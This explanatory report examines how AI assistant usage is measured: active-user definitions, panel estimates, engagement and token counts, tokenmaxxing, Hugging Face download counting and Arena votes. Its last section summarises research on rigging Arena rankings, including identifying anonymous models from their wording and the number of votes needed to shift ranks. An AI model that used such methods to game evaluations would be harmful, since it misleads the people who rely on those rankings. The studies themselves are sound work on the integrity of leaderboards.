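The number of active users probably depends much more on the definition of "active" when an assistant is embedded in another product. Suppose a messaging app puts its assistant in the search bar. In one month, 1,000 people open the app and 400 tap the search bar, most of them to find an old conversation. The app shows 150 of them a machine-written answer, and 60 deliberately type a question to the assistant. The company could defend 400, 150 or 60 as its number of monthly users, depending on whether it counts people who opened the assistant, saw its output or prompted it. The counts for a standalone assistant would be much closer together, since hardly anyone opens one by accident.

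The definitions behind the best-known totals are hard to compare:

| Assistant | Company's figure | Period | Where people meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2bn, September 2026 | Week | Its own app and website |
| Gemini | 1bn, August 2026 | Month | Its own app and website, Android phones |
| Meta AI | 1bn, May 2025 | Month | WhatsApp, Instagram and other Meta apps, its own app |
| Grok | 117m, March 2026 | Month | Its own app and website, the social network X |
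| Claude | None published | – | Its own app and website, coding tools |

By these counts Meta AI reached a billion users 20 months after launch, Gemini after about 41, and ChatGPT after about 44. The counts can't be put in a single order from strict to loose. The News in Data considers ChatGPT's stricter because it is weekly, and it is stricter in that respect. But it may be looser about identity, because OpenAI counts cookies as well as accounts, while everyone who uses WhatsApp or Instagram has an account there. ChatGPT's count is stricter about the qualifying action, because people have to go to ChatGPT deliberately, whereas they may come across Meta AI while looking for a friend's message.

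Records depend on the same choices. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reported Sensor Tower's finding in June 2026, more than a year after Meta claimed a billion users for Meta AI. Both claims can be true, because Sensor Tower counted users of an app, and most of Meta AI's audience uses it within other apps. Meta hasn't updated its total since May 2025, so no official count reflects the surge in installs of the separate Meta AI app in spring 2026.

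SpaceX, which owns both X and Grok's developer xAI, had to describe its business to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In that filing it reported about 550 million monthly users for X, although Social Media Today noticed that X had claimed 600 million for the previous two years. The legal setting may have led to a more careful number. SpaceX also reported 117 million monthly users for Grok but, according to The News in Data, did not explain how it counts Grok use inside X. That omission could matter a lot, because X users can ask Grok about a post without ever visiting Grok's own app.

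Other people build on the undefined figure. Social Media Today divides 117 million by X's 550 million users and concludes that only about 21% of X's users use Grok. That assumes all of Grok's users are on X. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* estimates that Grok draws some users from X but is mostly building a separate audience. If half of the 117 million never used X, the share would be under 11%. Fortune (2026) divides Grok's 1.9 million subscribers by the same 117 million to calculate that 1.6% of its users pay. If many of the 117 million are X users who once pressed a button under a post, the paying share among people who seek Grok out is higher. If X's own subscribers get Grok as part of their plan, the comparison is even less clear.

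Even a subscriber count can broaden to include more kinds of plans. OpenAI announced 100 million paid ChatGPT plans in December 2026, compared with 50 million in February. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, points out that the December number includes both consumer and business plans, while the February number covered only consumer plans. If 20 million of the 100 million were business plans, consumer plans would have grown by 60%, not 100%. Growth of 60% in under ten months is still very fast, so the broader count exaggerates a real trend.

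Usage counts can also depend on what people use an assistant for. Some analysts compare assistants with search engines by counting sessions, meaning visits, in which people use the assistant to look something up. Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that an updated industry report put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month but dropped its comparison with search engines because it could no longer compare the two reliably. A visit to an assistant can include a search, a rewritten email and a bit of code, while search engines now show AI answers themselves.

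### Accounts that belong to agents

Software agents make all three choices harder. Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and people mostly watch, opened in January 2026 and within days advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. In February the security firm Wiz, which had found the site's database open to anyone, reported that about 17,000 people owned those agents, roughly 88 each. Wiz also found that one person could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a model or a person sending posts. Many commentators had taken the 1.5 million figure as a sign that a society of machines was forming.

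The 1.5 million figure was a correct count of registrations, but it was 88 times the number of people, a much larger error than cookies plausibly cause. It was also a poor count of working agents, since registering an agent took one line of code and the agent didn't have to do anything afterwards.

For assistants, the more common problem will probably be one owner with one agent that runs every day. Suppose 100 million people each open an assistant once a month, and each has set up an agent that checks their email every morning. If the company counts only what people do, it has about 3.3 million daily users and a DAU/MAU ratio of 3.3%. If an agent's activity also makes its owner's account active, the company has 100 million daily users and a ratio of 100%, though no person opens the assistant more often. The larger count has some justification, because some of these owners do get value every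 day. But the ratio no longer measures habit, and someone who set up an agent and forgot about it would count as active every day. A company could report days with human activity and days with agent activity separately, much as Meta's internal data distinguishes people who prompt Muse from everyone else.

### Estimates from outside

Investors and journalists who don't trust company counts, or who want a number the company doesn't publish, turn to Sensor Tower, Apptopia or Similarweb. Such firms can't see an assistant's servers, so they work from panels, groups of people whose phones or browsers report what they use, often in return for a free app. They combine the panel with figures that some developers share and with public data such as store rankings. They estimate the rest with a statistical model fitted to products whose true numbers they know.

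The panel step works roughly as follows. The firm divides the population into groups, such as age bands within a country, and measures the share of panel members in each group who use the assistant. It multiplies each share by the size of the group and adds up the results:

$$\hat{U} = \sum_g N_g\,\hat{p}_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of that group's panel members who use the assistant. Say a country has 50 million people under 35, of whom 40% use an assistant, and 50 million older people, of whom 10% do. The true number of users is 25 million. If 80% of the panel is under 35, applying the panel's overall usage rate to the whole population gives 34 million, and weighting by age gives the correct 25 million.

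Weighting corrects only for differences the firm knows about. People who install a free tool and agree to share their data may be keener on new software than others their age. If 50% of the younger panel members and 15% of the older ones use the assistant, the weighted estimate is 32.5 million, which is 30% too high. With a panel of 10,000, random error would be about a million users either way, much smaller than the bias of 7.5 million. Expanding the panel to a million people would cut the random error to a tenth but leave the bias unchanged.

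Bias can change the ranking of assistants when it affects some more than others. Panels tend to cover personal phones better than office computers, because employers often forbid extra software. If two assistants have 20 million users each, and a panel misses a tenth of the first one's users and half of the second's, who use it only at work, the estimates will be 18 million and 10 million. Claude is an obvious candidate for this kind of undercount because it has a large business audience.

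Outside estimates also mislead when people change how they reach a product. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. The traffic data, from Similarweb, covers the website but not the apps, and Epoch AI suggests that people moved to the apps. That probably explains most of the gap, given how many people downloaded the app that year. The gap could also arise if newer users visited less often or if OpenAI had broadened its count.

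In May 2026, Google announced that Gemini had 900 million monthly users, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Sensor Tower applies one method to every app, which helps when comparing assistants, but it may miss people who reach Gemini through a feature of their Android phone. Google may also define use loosely. Either could account for the difference of 238 million, and probably both contribute.

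Anthropic publishes no count of Claude's users to check outside estimates against. Sensor Tower estimated 245 million monthly users in May 2026, while Similarweb estimated 157 million in August. Similarweb's number covers only the mobile app, so the two would be consistent if roughly 90 million people used Claude only on a computer. That is plausible for a product that many people use for work, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Estimates of growth agree much better. Similarweb estimates that Claude's app grew about 17-fold in the year to August, and Apptopia estimates that Claude's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose about 13-fold between December and July. These are different quantities over different periods, but both rose steeply, and that trend is more trustworthy than either estimate of total users.

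Market shares have all of these problems too. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported the drop in June, although ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. Among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alone, Sensor Tower's May figures give ChatGPT a share of 55%. Replacing its estimate for Gemini with Google's own 900 million lowers that to 49%, so the choice of source for a rival's users can determine whether ChatGPT's share is above 50%. ChatGPT's share can also fall without it losing any users. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 60 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share goes from 100% to 62.5%.

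## Engagement counts: messages, time, retention and tokens

A count of active users treats someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with an assistant all day. Engagement counts capture the difference by adding up messages, minutes, return visits or tokens. But each of them can rise when the product gets worse, and fall when it gets better:

| Measure | What the company logs | What can raise it without helping the user | What can lower it while the user benefits |
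|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Each request a user sends | Wrong answers, replies that end in a question | One request that completes a whole job |
| Time | Minutes with the app open | Slow or wordy replies | Faster, shorter answers |
| Return visits | Activity on a later day | Notifications, special offers | Solving a problem for good |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Resent history, agents stuck in loops | More efficient models |

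### Messages, minutes and return visits

Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant one question. If every answer is right and complete, the log contains 100 user messages. If 20 answers are wrong, and each of those 20 people sends one message pointing out the mistake and another asking again, it contains 140. The assistant could also reach 140 without any mistakes by ending every reply with an offer such as "Would you like this as a table?", if 40 people type "yes". Some of them want a table and others would have preferred to get it in the first reply, but each "yes" adds one message either way.

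A better assistant can lead users to send fewer messages. A programmer who used to need 30 exchanges to get a small program written may now hand the whole job to an agent in one. Messages per user would then fall even though the product had become more useful.

Time has similar problems. If someone asks ten questions, taking 40 seconds instead of ten to answer each one adds five minutes of measured engagement. Padding each reply with 200 unnecessary words adds over eight minutes at a reading speed of 240 words a minute. But a longer wait can be worthwhile, for example when a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, gets a hard question right.

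Notifications bring people back whether or not they had a reason to return. Some are useful, such as a message that an agent has finished a job. A developer can measure their effect by switching them off for a randomly chosen share of users and comparing how many people in each group return. Published totals of return visits don't separate visits caused by notifications from other visits.

### When a good answer ends the session

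Two people ask different assistants why their internet connection keeps dropping. The first gets the right fix, sends one message and leaves after a minute. The second gets several wrong suggestions, sends six messages and gives up after 15 minutes. The second assistant scores higher on messages, time and probably tokens.

It helps to split the message count into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{messages}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{messages}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}}$$

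For tasks of similar difficulty, fewer messages per task is usually better, while more tasks per user suggests that people found earlier answers useful. An assistant that needs two messages for each of 30 tasks a month has the same total, 60 messages, as one that needs ten for each of six tasks. Separating messages per task from tasks per user requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. That looks feasible, at least roughly, since the data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) already relies on a classifier that sorts messages into 53 categories.

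When a user sends one message and then stops, it is unclear whether the answer helped. If they ask the same question again the next day, the first answer probably failed, while copying the answer out of the app shows that they at least thought it was good. But a user may also copy a confident wrong answer and not ask again. Coming back weeks later with a different question is better evidence, but it is slow to collect, and an assistant that teaches people to solve such problems themselves would score worse on it.

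### Retention curves

A retention curve plots retention day by day for the people who signed up in a given period. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 new accounts in January, 5,000 in February, when its image generator goes viral, and 1,000 in March:

| Sign-up group | New accounts | Active on day 1 | Active on day 7 | Active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 18% |
| February | 5,000 | 30% | 12% | 5% |
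| March | 1,000 | 45% | 30% | 22% |

Retention of ordinary newcomers rose from 18% to 22%, but day-30 retention across all 7,000 accounts was about 9%. The company could truthfully quote 22% or 9%.

The choice of whom to include within one month's group can matter even more. Suppose 700 of January's accounts sent a message in the first week, including everyone who was still active on day 30, and 240 people used the assistant on at least three days that week. Just before day 30 the company emails everyone who has gone quiet, offering free images. This brings back 100 people, all of them from the 700 and 15 of them from the 240:

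| Starting group | Size | Active on day 30 without the email | Active on day 30 with the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new account | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 280 (28%) |
| Sent a message in the first week | 700 | 180 (26%) | 280 (40%) |
| Active on three days in the first week | 240 | 120 (50%) | 135 (56%) |

These percentages are all accurate. If the 100 people use their free images and leave again, the curve will drop back within days. A sudden rise in a retention curve is therefore a reason to ask what the company sent its users that week.

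OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up depends on similar choices. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of the accounts created between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until the end of May, so only accounts from roughly the first six weeks could have reached six months. OpenAI left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and doesn't explain in its description of the chart how it treats people who stopped later. If 100 new users each send four messages a day, and six months later half have left and the rest send six, the average has risen by 50% among those who stayed but fallen by 25% across the original 100. OpenAI also reports that users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, but that count is cumulative, so it can never fall.

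Outside estimates of retention also depend on which users are tracked. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites estimates from the data firm Yipit that ChatGPT kept 50% of its desktop users after 12 months and Gemini kept 25%. Among paying users the figures were 68% and 57%, so ChatGPT's retention was about a fifth higher than Gemini's rather than double. Paying users have already shown some commitment, and the desktop figures may count someone who switched to the phone app as lost.

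Retention can still show that a product is weak when its download count is high. OpenAI's video app Sora had more than 12 million downloads, but Moore and Moore cite a Sensor Tower estimate that fewer than 8% of its users remained after 30 days, compared with over 30% for top consumer apps.

### Why tokens are a poor head count

Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, cites OpenAI's estimate that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. If each answer takes 300 tokens, someone who asks ten such questions a day uses about 100,000 tokens a month. A reasoning model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens for a single question.

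Agents use far more, because at each step the software may send the model the whole history of the job again. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises developers to store the history in a managed memory rather than resend it. If the instructions take $B$ tokens and each step adds $d$ tokens to the history, an agent that takes $n$ steps reads this many tokens in total:

$$nB + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 added per step, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over a 50-step job, some 4,000 times as many as the short question and answer use. A 100-step job takes about 5.2 million, so an agent that struggles and needs twice as many steps uses almost four times as many tokens.

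Using more tokens can make the work worse. Astrum and Schlangen (2026), in *Guide to AI Tokenomics*, a Google guide for programmers, warn that surplus context causes models to forget instructions and make things up. IT Brief Australia describes similar guidance that agents repeatedly scanning a project for something to do can quickly use up a token budget unless someone sets limits. Better models can also lower the token count. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. If some of that saving came from using fewer tokens, the same work now produces a lower count.

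Google nevertheless presents token totals as a headline figure. In the company's *Q3 earnings call* in 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said monthly volume had grown from 980 trillion tokens in July to over 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion). By 2026 it was over 3.2 quadrillion across Google's consumer and developer products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Using that many tokens would take 32 billion people, about four times the world's population, if each asked ten short questions a day, but only 4.5 million if each used AI as heavily as the average Meta employee did in early 2026. The Decoder argued that the 1.3 quadrillion figure mostly reflected computing effort rather than real usage.

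Tokens and users also grow at different rates. The Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year, growing by about half to more than 1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Traffic from developers whose software calls Google's models directly rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, roughly as much as all of Google's products processed a year earlier.

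### Shares on routing services

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies through one account. It ranks models by how many tokens it processes for them, and people sometimes interpret the rankings as market share.

Token rankings from routing platforms cover a small and unusual part of the market. They leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from Anthropic directly. Ramp, a payments company, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that only 3.6% of businesses in its data used routing platforms. Those businesses may well be more willing than most to switch models to save money. Because the rankings count tokens, one firm that runs agents overnight can outweigh thousands of light users, and a wordy model gets a larger share than a concise one for the same work.

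Free promotional periods distort the shares further. Suppose a service handles 100 billion tokens a day for models A, B and C, and another company launches model D free for two weeks. Each of the older models loses 6 billion tokens a day to D. Developers also use D for 60 billion tokens' worth of bulk jobs they would never pay for, such as labelling old documents. When the free period ends, the bulk jobs stop and two thirds of the traffic that had switched goes back:

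| Model | Before | During the free period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40bn (40%) | 34bn (21%) | 38bn (38%) |
| B | 35bn (35%) | 29bn (18%) | 33bn (33%) |
| C | 25bn (25%) | 19bn (12%) | 23bn (23%) |
| D | – | 78bn (49%) | 6bn (6%) |

During the promotion, D handles almost half of all tokens, and A's share falls by nearly half even though A has lost only 15% of its traffic. D's 6% share at full price is much better evidence of what developers think of it, but nobody can know that share until the promotion ends.

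### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026, employees at several large companies deliberately raised their token counts because their employers ranked or rewarded AI use. People called this "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard, named "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude, that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff. Their total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 700 million per employee. Munis calculates that the top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta engineers described the top users' work as throwaway. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after The Information reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for its removal. The company kept a separate official dashboard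 for engineers' token use.

A Microsoft engineer who worried about looking like a light user told Gergely that they asked the AI questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features they never meant to build. Salesforce showed staff a minimum expected level of spending, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Many of its developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which keeps pushing the average up if enough people do it.

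Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their use of its Kiro coding platform. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees feared that managers watched it anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May. It announced that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, while it told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a beta version that only some employees used. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, admitted to staff that the ranking had created extra costs. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that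 Amazon published engineering guidelines in October that distinguish using more tokens from delivering more value.

Other companies limited their AI spending. According to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026), Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. AT&T restricted some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026).

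Padding also raises the figures of the companies that sell the models. Each wasted token adds to their volume and, because the employer pays for it, to their revenue. Investors who look at revenue because they distrust usage counts therefore still see an inflated figure.

The cost of Meta's 30 days of token use is uncertain. Gergely values it at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and suggests the real bill could still have been over $100 million after discounts. At Munis's price of $5 per million tokens, it would be about $300 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which implies about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. Even if all of Meta's tokens came from Anthropic, $100 million would be under 3% of one such month's revenue, and only part of Meta's token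 use was padding.

Tokenmaxxing probably accounts for some of AI vendors' growth, but not most of it. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that it boosted revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly token spending had already risen 13-fold in the year to January 2026, and Anthropic's 45% growth came after several large customers had scrapped rankings or imposed caps.

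There were signs of a slowdown among the heaviest spenders. In August the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spent $7,205 per employee, down 9.7% from July, though Ramp cautions that the estimate is volatile and that many engineers take August off. Fortune (2026) puts this group's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue at about 80%, so a cut of that size across the whole group would remove nearly 8% of that revenue. The effective price of a million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, so token use could rise by about 70% without any growth in revenue.

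### The case for engagement counts

Engagement is still more expensive to fake than downloads, as the prices of paid install offers suggest. Faking 30-day retention means paying people to keep coming back for a month, or running scripts for that long without getting caught. To raise a token total the size of Google's by 1%, an outsider would have to buy 32 trillion tokens a month, for about $22 million at Ramp's average price. A developer padding its own total would pay only for the computing. Tokenmaxxing spread because the employees were spending their employers' money, so the cost didn't deter them.

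Usage logs can also correct what people say about themselves. Someone who reports using an assistant every day may be remembering one busy week. An employee may exaggerate their use to a boss who wants more of it, or hide it from one who disapproves. Logs don't depend on memory or honesty, although people who know someone is watching may change what they do, as the Microsoft engineer did.

Shopify, which built the first token leaderboard Gergely knows of, got useful information from its counts. It renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off access when someone's spending spikes until that person renews it. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems, which a staff survey would probably have missed. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also talks to the heaviest spenders about their work. Thawar told Gergely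 that seeing who had the highest cost per token was more interesting than seeing who spent the most overall, because developers with expensive tokens were doing in-depth work.

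## Open-model downloads and public votes

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. As a result, nobody has a log of all the messages people send it. Analysts mostly judge an open model's popularity by its download count on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The best-known public ranking of both open and closed models is based on votes from visitors, who choose which of two answers they prefer. Download counts and votes are easier to game than a company's count of its own users because outsiders can add to them for free.

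### What Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face may contain dozens of files, since developers often split large models into parts or offer them in several formats. Counting every file would let one person add dozens of downloads in a minute, so the site counts only requests to its servers for certain "query files" in each model, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The default is a small settings file called config.json, or one of three similar files. A request counts whether the software asks for the file itself or only for information about it, such as its size. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring the model.

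The rules differ by library, meaning the software package that loads the model:

| Type of model | Files that count | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A settings file | One full copy usually adds one download |
| NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit | Every file ending in .nemo | Two such files add two downloads |
| GGUF, a format popular on personal computers | Every GGUF file | Copying a folder with 12 versions adds 12 |
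| Diffusers, for image generation | An index file and the main weight files | Includes people who fetch the weights by hand |

A library's maintainers can propose their own rule for counting downloads, and a model that doesn't match its library's rule may show none. A Hugging Face forum discussion, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), lists a case from April 2026 in which models for the mflux library showed zero downloads.

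Hugging Face's standard download figure for models doesn't merge repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. An organisation can pay for anonymised logs of requests for its own models and work out the number of unique downloaders, but an outsider comparing several developers can't. For a dataset, the site counts everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

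A researcher who downloads a model once and uses it offline every day for a year adds one download to its count. A software company that tests its product 200 times a day, each time on a fresh rented machine that downloads the model again, adds 6,000 every 30 days, perhaps without anyone reading an answer.

### Noise, and totals that fall

*Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post by Hugging Face employee yjernite, explains that a download count depends on many choices, some of them invisible to outsiders. Repeated use of a saved copy goes uncounted. Rented machines often have a new internet address each time they start, so an analyst who identifies users by address may count one machine many times. People on the same virtual private network can share an address, so the analyst may also count several people as one. Hugging Face removes some downloads as spam, sometimes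 after it has already displayed them. The post advises researchers to treat the counts as noisy and to allow for this when they present findings.

The site publishes two totals for each model. One covers the last 30 days, so it falls whenever a busy day drops out of the window. The other covers all time and ought only to rise. But in June 2026 a forum user who recorded it daily found that it had fallen for several popular models:

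| Model | 8 June | 13 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.70m | 18.00m | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11.18m | 10.78m | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.69m | 6.00m | −10.4% |

An employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it, but did not give a cause. Spam removal, a changed counting rule or a bug could produce such a fall. Estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have given about minus 376,000 for the smaller Qwen model on 9 June. Another forum user sensibly suggested recording such falls as revisions. Increases can be revisions too, but outsiders cannot tell them from growth.

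npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, chose a cruder count. In npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post on a blog it has since discontinued, the company explained that it counted every package file its servers successfully delivered. That included deliveries to build servers, to robots that download every package for analysis, and to mirrors, which keep copies of the whole registry. Dozens of servers copied each new version as soon as an author published it. If 30 mirrors do this, an author who releases a trivial update every day gets 900 downloads a month with no users.

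npm gave two reasons for not filtering out the robots. Doing so accurately is hard, and some authors care about automated downloads, because build servers are the natural users of a testing tool. It recommended treating the numbers as a rough sign of popularity and never as a number of users. The same caution applies to Hugging Face, which also counts requests that deliver no file.

### Ranking developers and countries

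Analysts nevertheless add up downloads to compare developers and countries. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, uses cumulative Hugging Face downloads to argue that Chinese developers have overtaken American ones.

Sums like these depend heavily on a few models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, ranked 2.3 million models by downloads and sampled one in every 100,000. The top model had 148,550,580 downloads, and none of the others whose counts they list had more than 102. They also found 21 models with more than 10 million downloads and 20 with more than 4,000 likes, but only two models were on both lists. One of the two, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small component rather than an assistant. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them, and programs download it automatically.

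Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a similar mismatch between downloads and likes across 66,909 models, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Part of the difference is due to timing, because they compared 30 days of downloads with all-time likes. They also note that downloads include automated retrievals, while likes are deliberate.

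An analyst can handle the extreme values by dropping them or by comparing medians. Suppose developer A has 40 models with 50,000 downloads each, and developer B has one small component with 30 million and nine models with 20,000 each. B's total is 15 times A's, but without the component, A's total is 11 times B's. Both rankings are valid, since B made the most-downloaded file and A's typical model is more popular. Wu and colleagues checked that their main findings about what distinguishes popular models stayed the same without the top 1% of downloads. Excluding the top 1% is reasonable in a study of typical models, but it would be a poor way to rank developers, because that group includes most of the models that people have heard of.

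### An experiment with inflated downloads

Faking downloads would matter more if a high count attracted real users. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this on the Python Package Index, the registry for Python software. They sampled 50,000 packages and kept the 23,965 that had at least five downloads by people rather than known bots. In early June 2023, they ran a script that downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages from this set 100 times. The median count in this group rose from about 20 to about 100. The other 19,142 packages were the comparison group.

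After the script stopped, the gap between the groups stayed between 72 and 75 downloads at each monthly check for four months. It would have widened if higher counts attracted users. The estimated extra growth at the median was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 downloads a day either way, so over 145 days the inflated count brought the typical package at most about 15 more downloads. The packages' GitHub pages got no more activity either. A smaller experiment in which the researchers bought GitHub stars for new packages also found no effect.

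The result is firm for the typical package but gives little evidence about rare successes. Because a few packages have enormous counts, the confidence interval for the mean effect was wide, from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more. Shen and colleagues also kept the manipulation small for ethical reasons, and a real campaign would be much larger and longer. Few people may also have seen the change, which could explain the null result. The registry's pages don't display download counts, so a developer would have had to look them up elsewhere.

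Hugging Face displays download counts and lets people sort models by them. A hundred extra downloads would move an obscure model past many others in that list, but nowhere near the first page. Getting there would take a far larger campaign than the one Shen and colleagues ran, and their results don't show whether it would be worthwhile. The researchers suggest that coding agents, which choose and install packages with little human oversight, may be easier to mislead than developers, who suffer the consequences of a bad choice. They propose testing this by showing agents packages with different download counts.

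The most useful finding about gaming may be how easily the script worked. It made about 482,000 downloads in under a week, and the registry's logs recorded them in the category that the researchers treat as human. The logs show which program made each request, so analysts can exclude known mirrors, but downloads by a script that uses the ordinary installer look like those of a person installing on many computers.

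### How votes become a rating

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie, after which the site reveals the models' names. Arena's annualised revenue was $100 million in June 2026. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that it raised money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but some of the AI developers whose models it ranks pay it for detailed analyses of those models based on users' feedback.

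The rating works on the assumption that the gap between two models' ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, determines how often one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A has 1500 points and B has 1400, A should win 64% of the time. Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both ratings after every vote:

$$R_A' = R_A + \mu\,(\gamma - P)$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie, and $\mu$ sets the step size. With $\mu = 4$, A gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points if it wins and loses 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 points if it loses, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

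Elo ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive. Arena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the probability of winning but looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. For two models that have only met each other, the best fit is simple:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{\text{A's wins}}{\text{B's wins}}$$

If models A and B have each won 500 votes against the other, they are level. Thirty dishonest votes for A would make the count 530 to 500 and give A a 10-point lead. If each had won 25,000 votes, the same thirty would give A a lead of only 0.2 points. The ratings of new and obscure models are therefore the easiest to manipulate, because those models have few votes.

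### How many votes it takes to move a model

The system relies on visitors not knowing which models they are judging. Huang and colleagues tested this anonymity in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) by training simple classifiers on answers from 22 models to recognise a given model by the words it uses. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Asking a model who it is also worked, but Arena already discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

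They then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million real votes, without touching the live site. The attacker sends prompts until the target model seems to be one of the pair, and votes only then:

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

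The number of prompts is about 65 times the number of votes because the target appears in only a small share of the pairs.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting on pairs that don't include it. This works because all the ratings in a Bradley–Terry fit are connected. If model C has often beaten model A, extra votes for A against B raise A's rating, which in turn raises C's. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use nearly every pair. In a simulation where the attacker always knew the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes raised the targets by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on pairs that included the target. The targets were middle- and low-ranked models, and the result doesn't carry over to top-ranked ones.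 A more realistic simulation, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, gave an average gain of three to five places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had.

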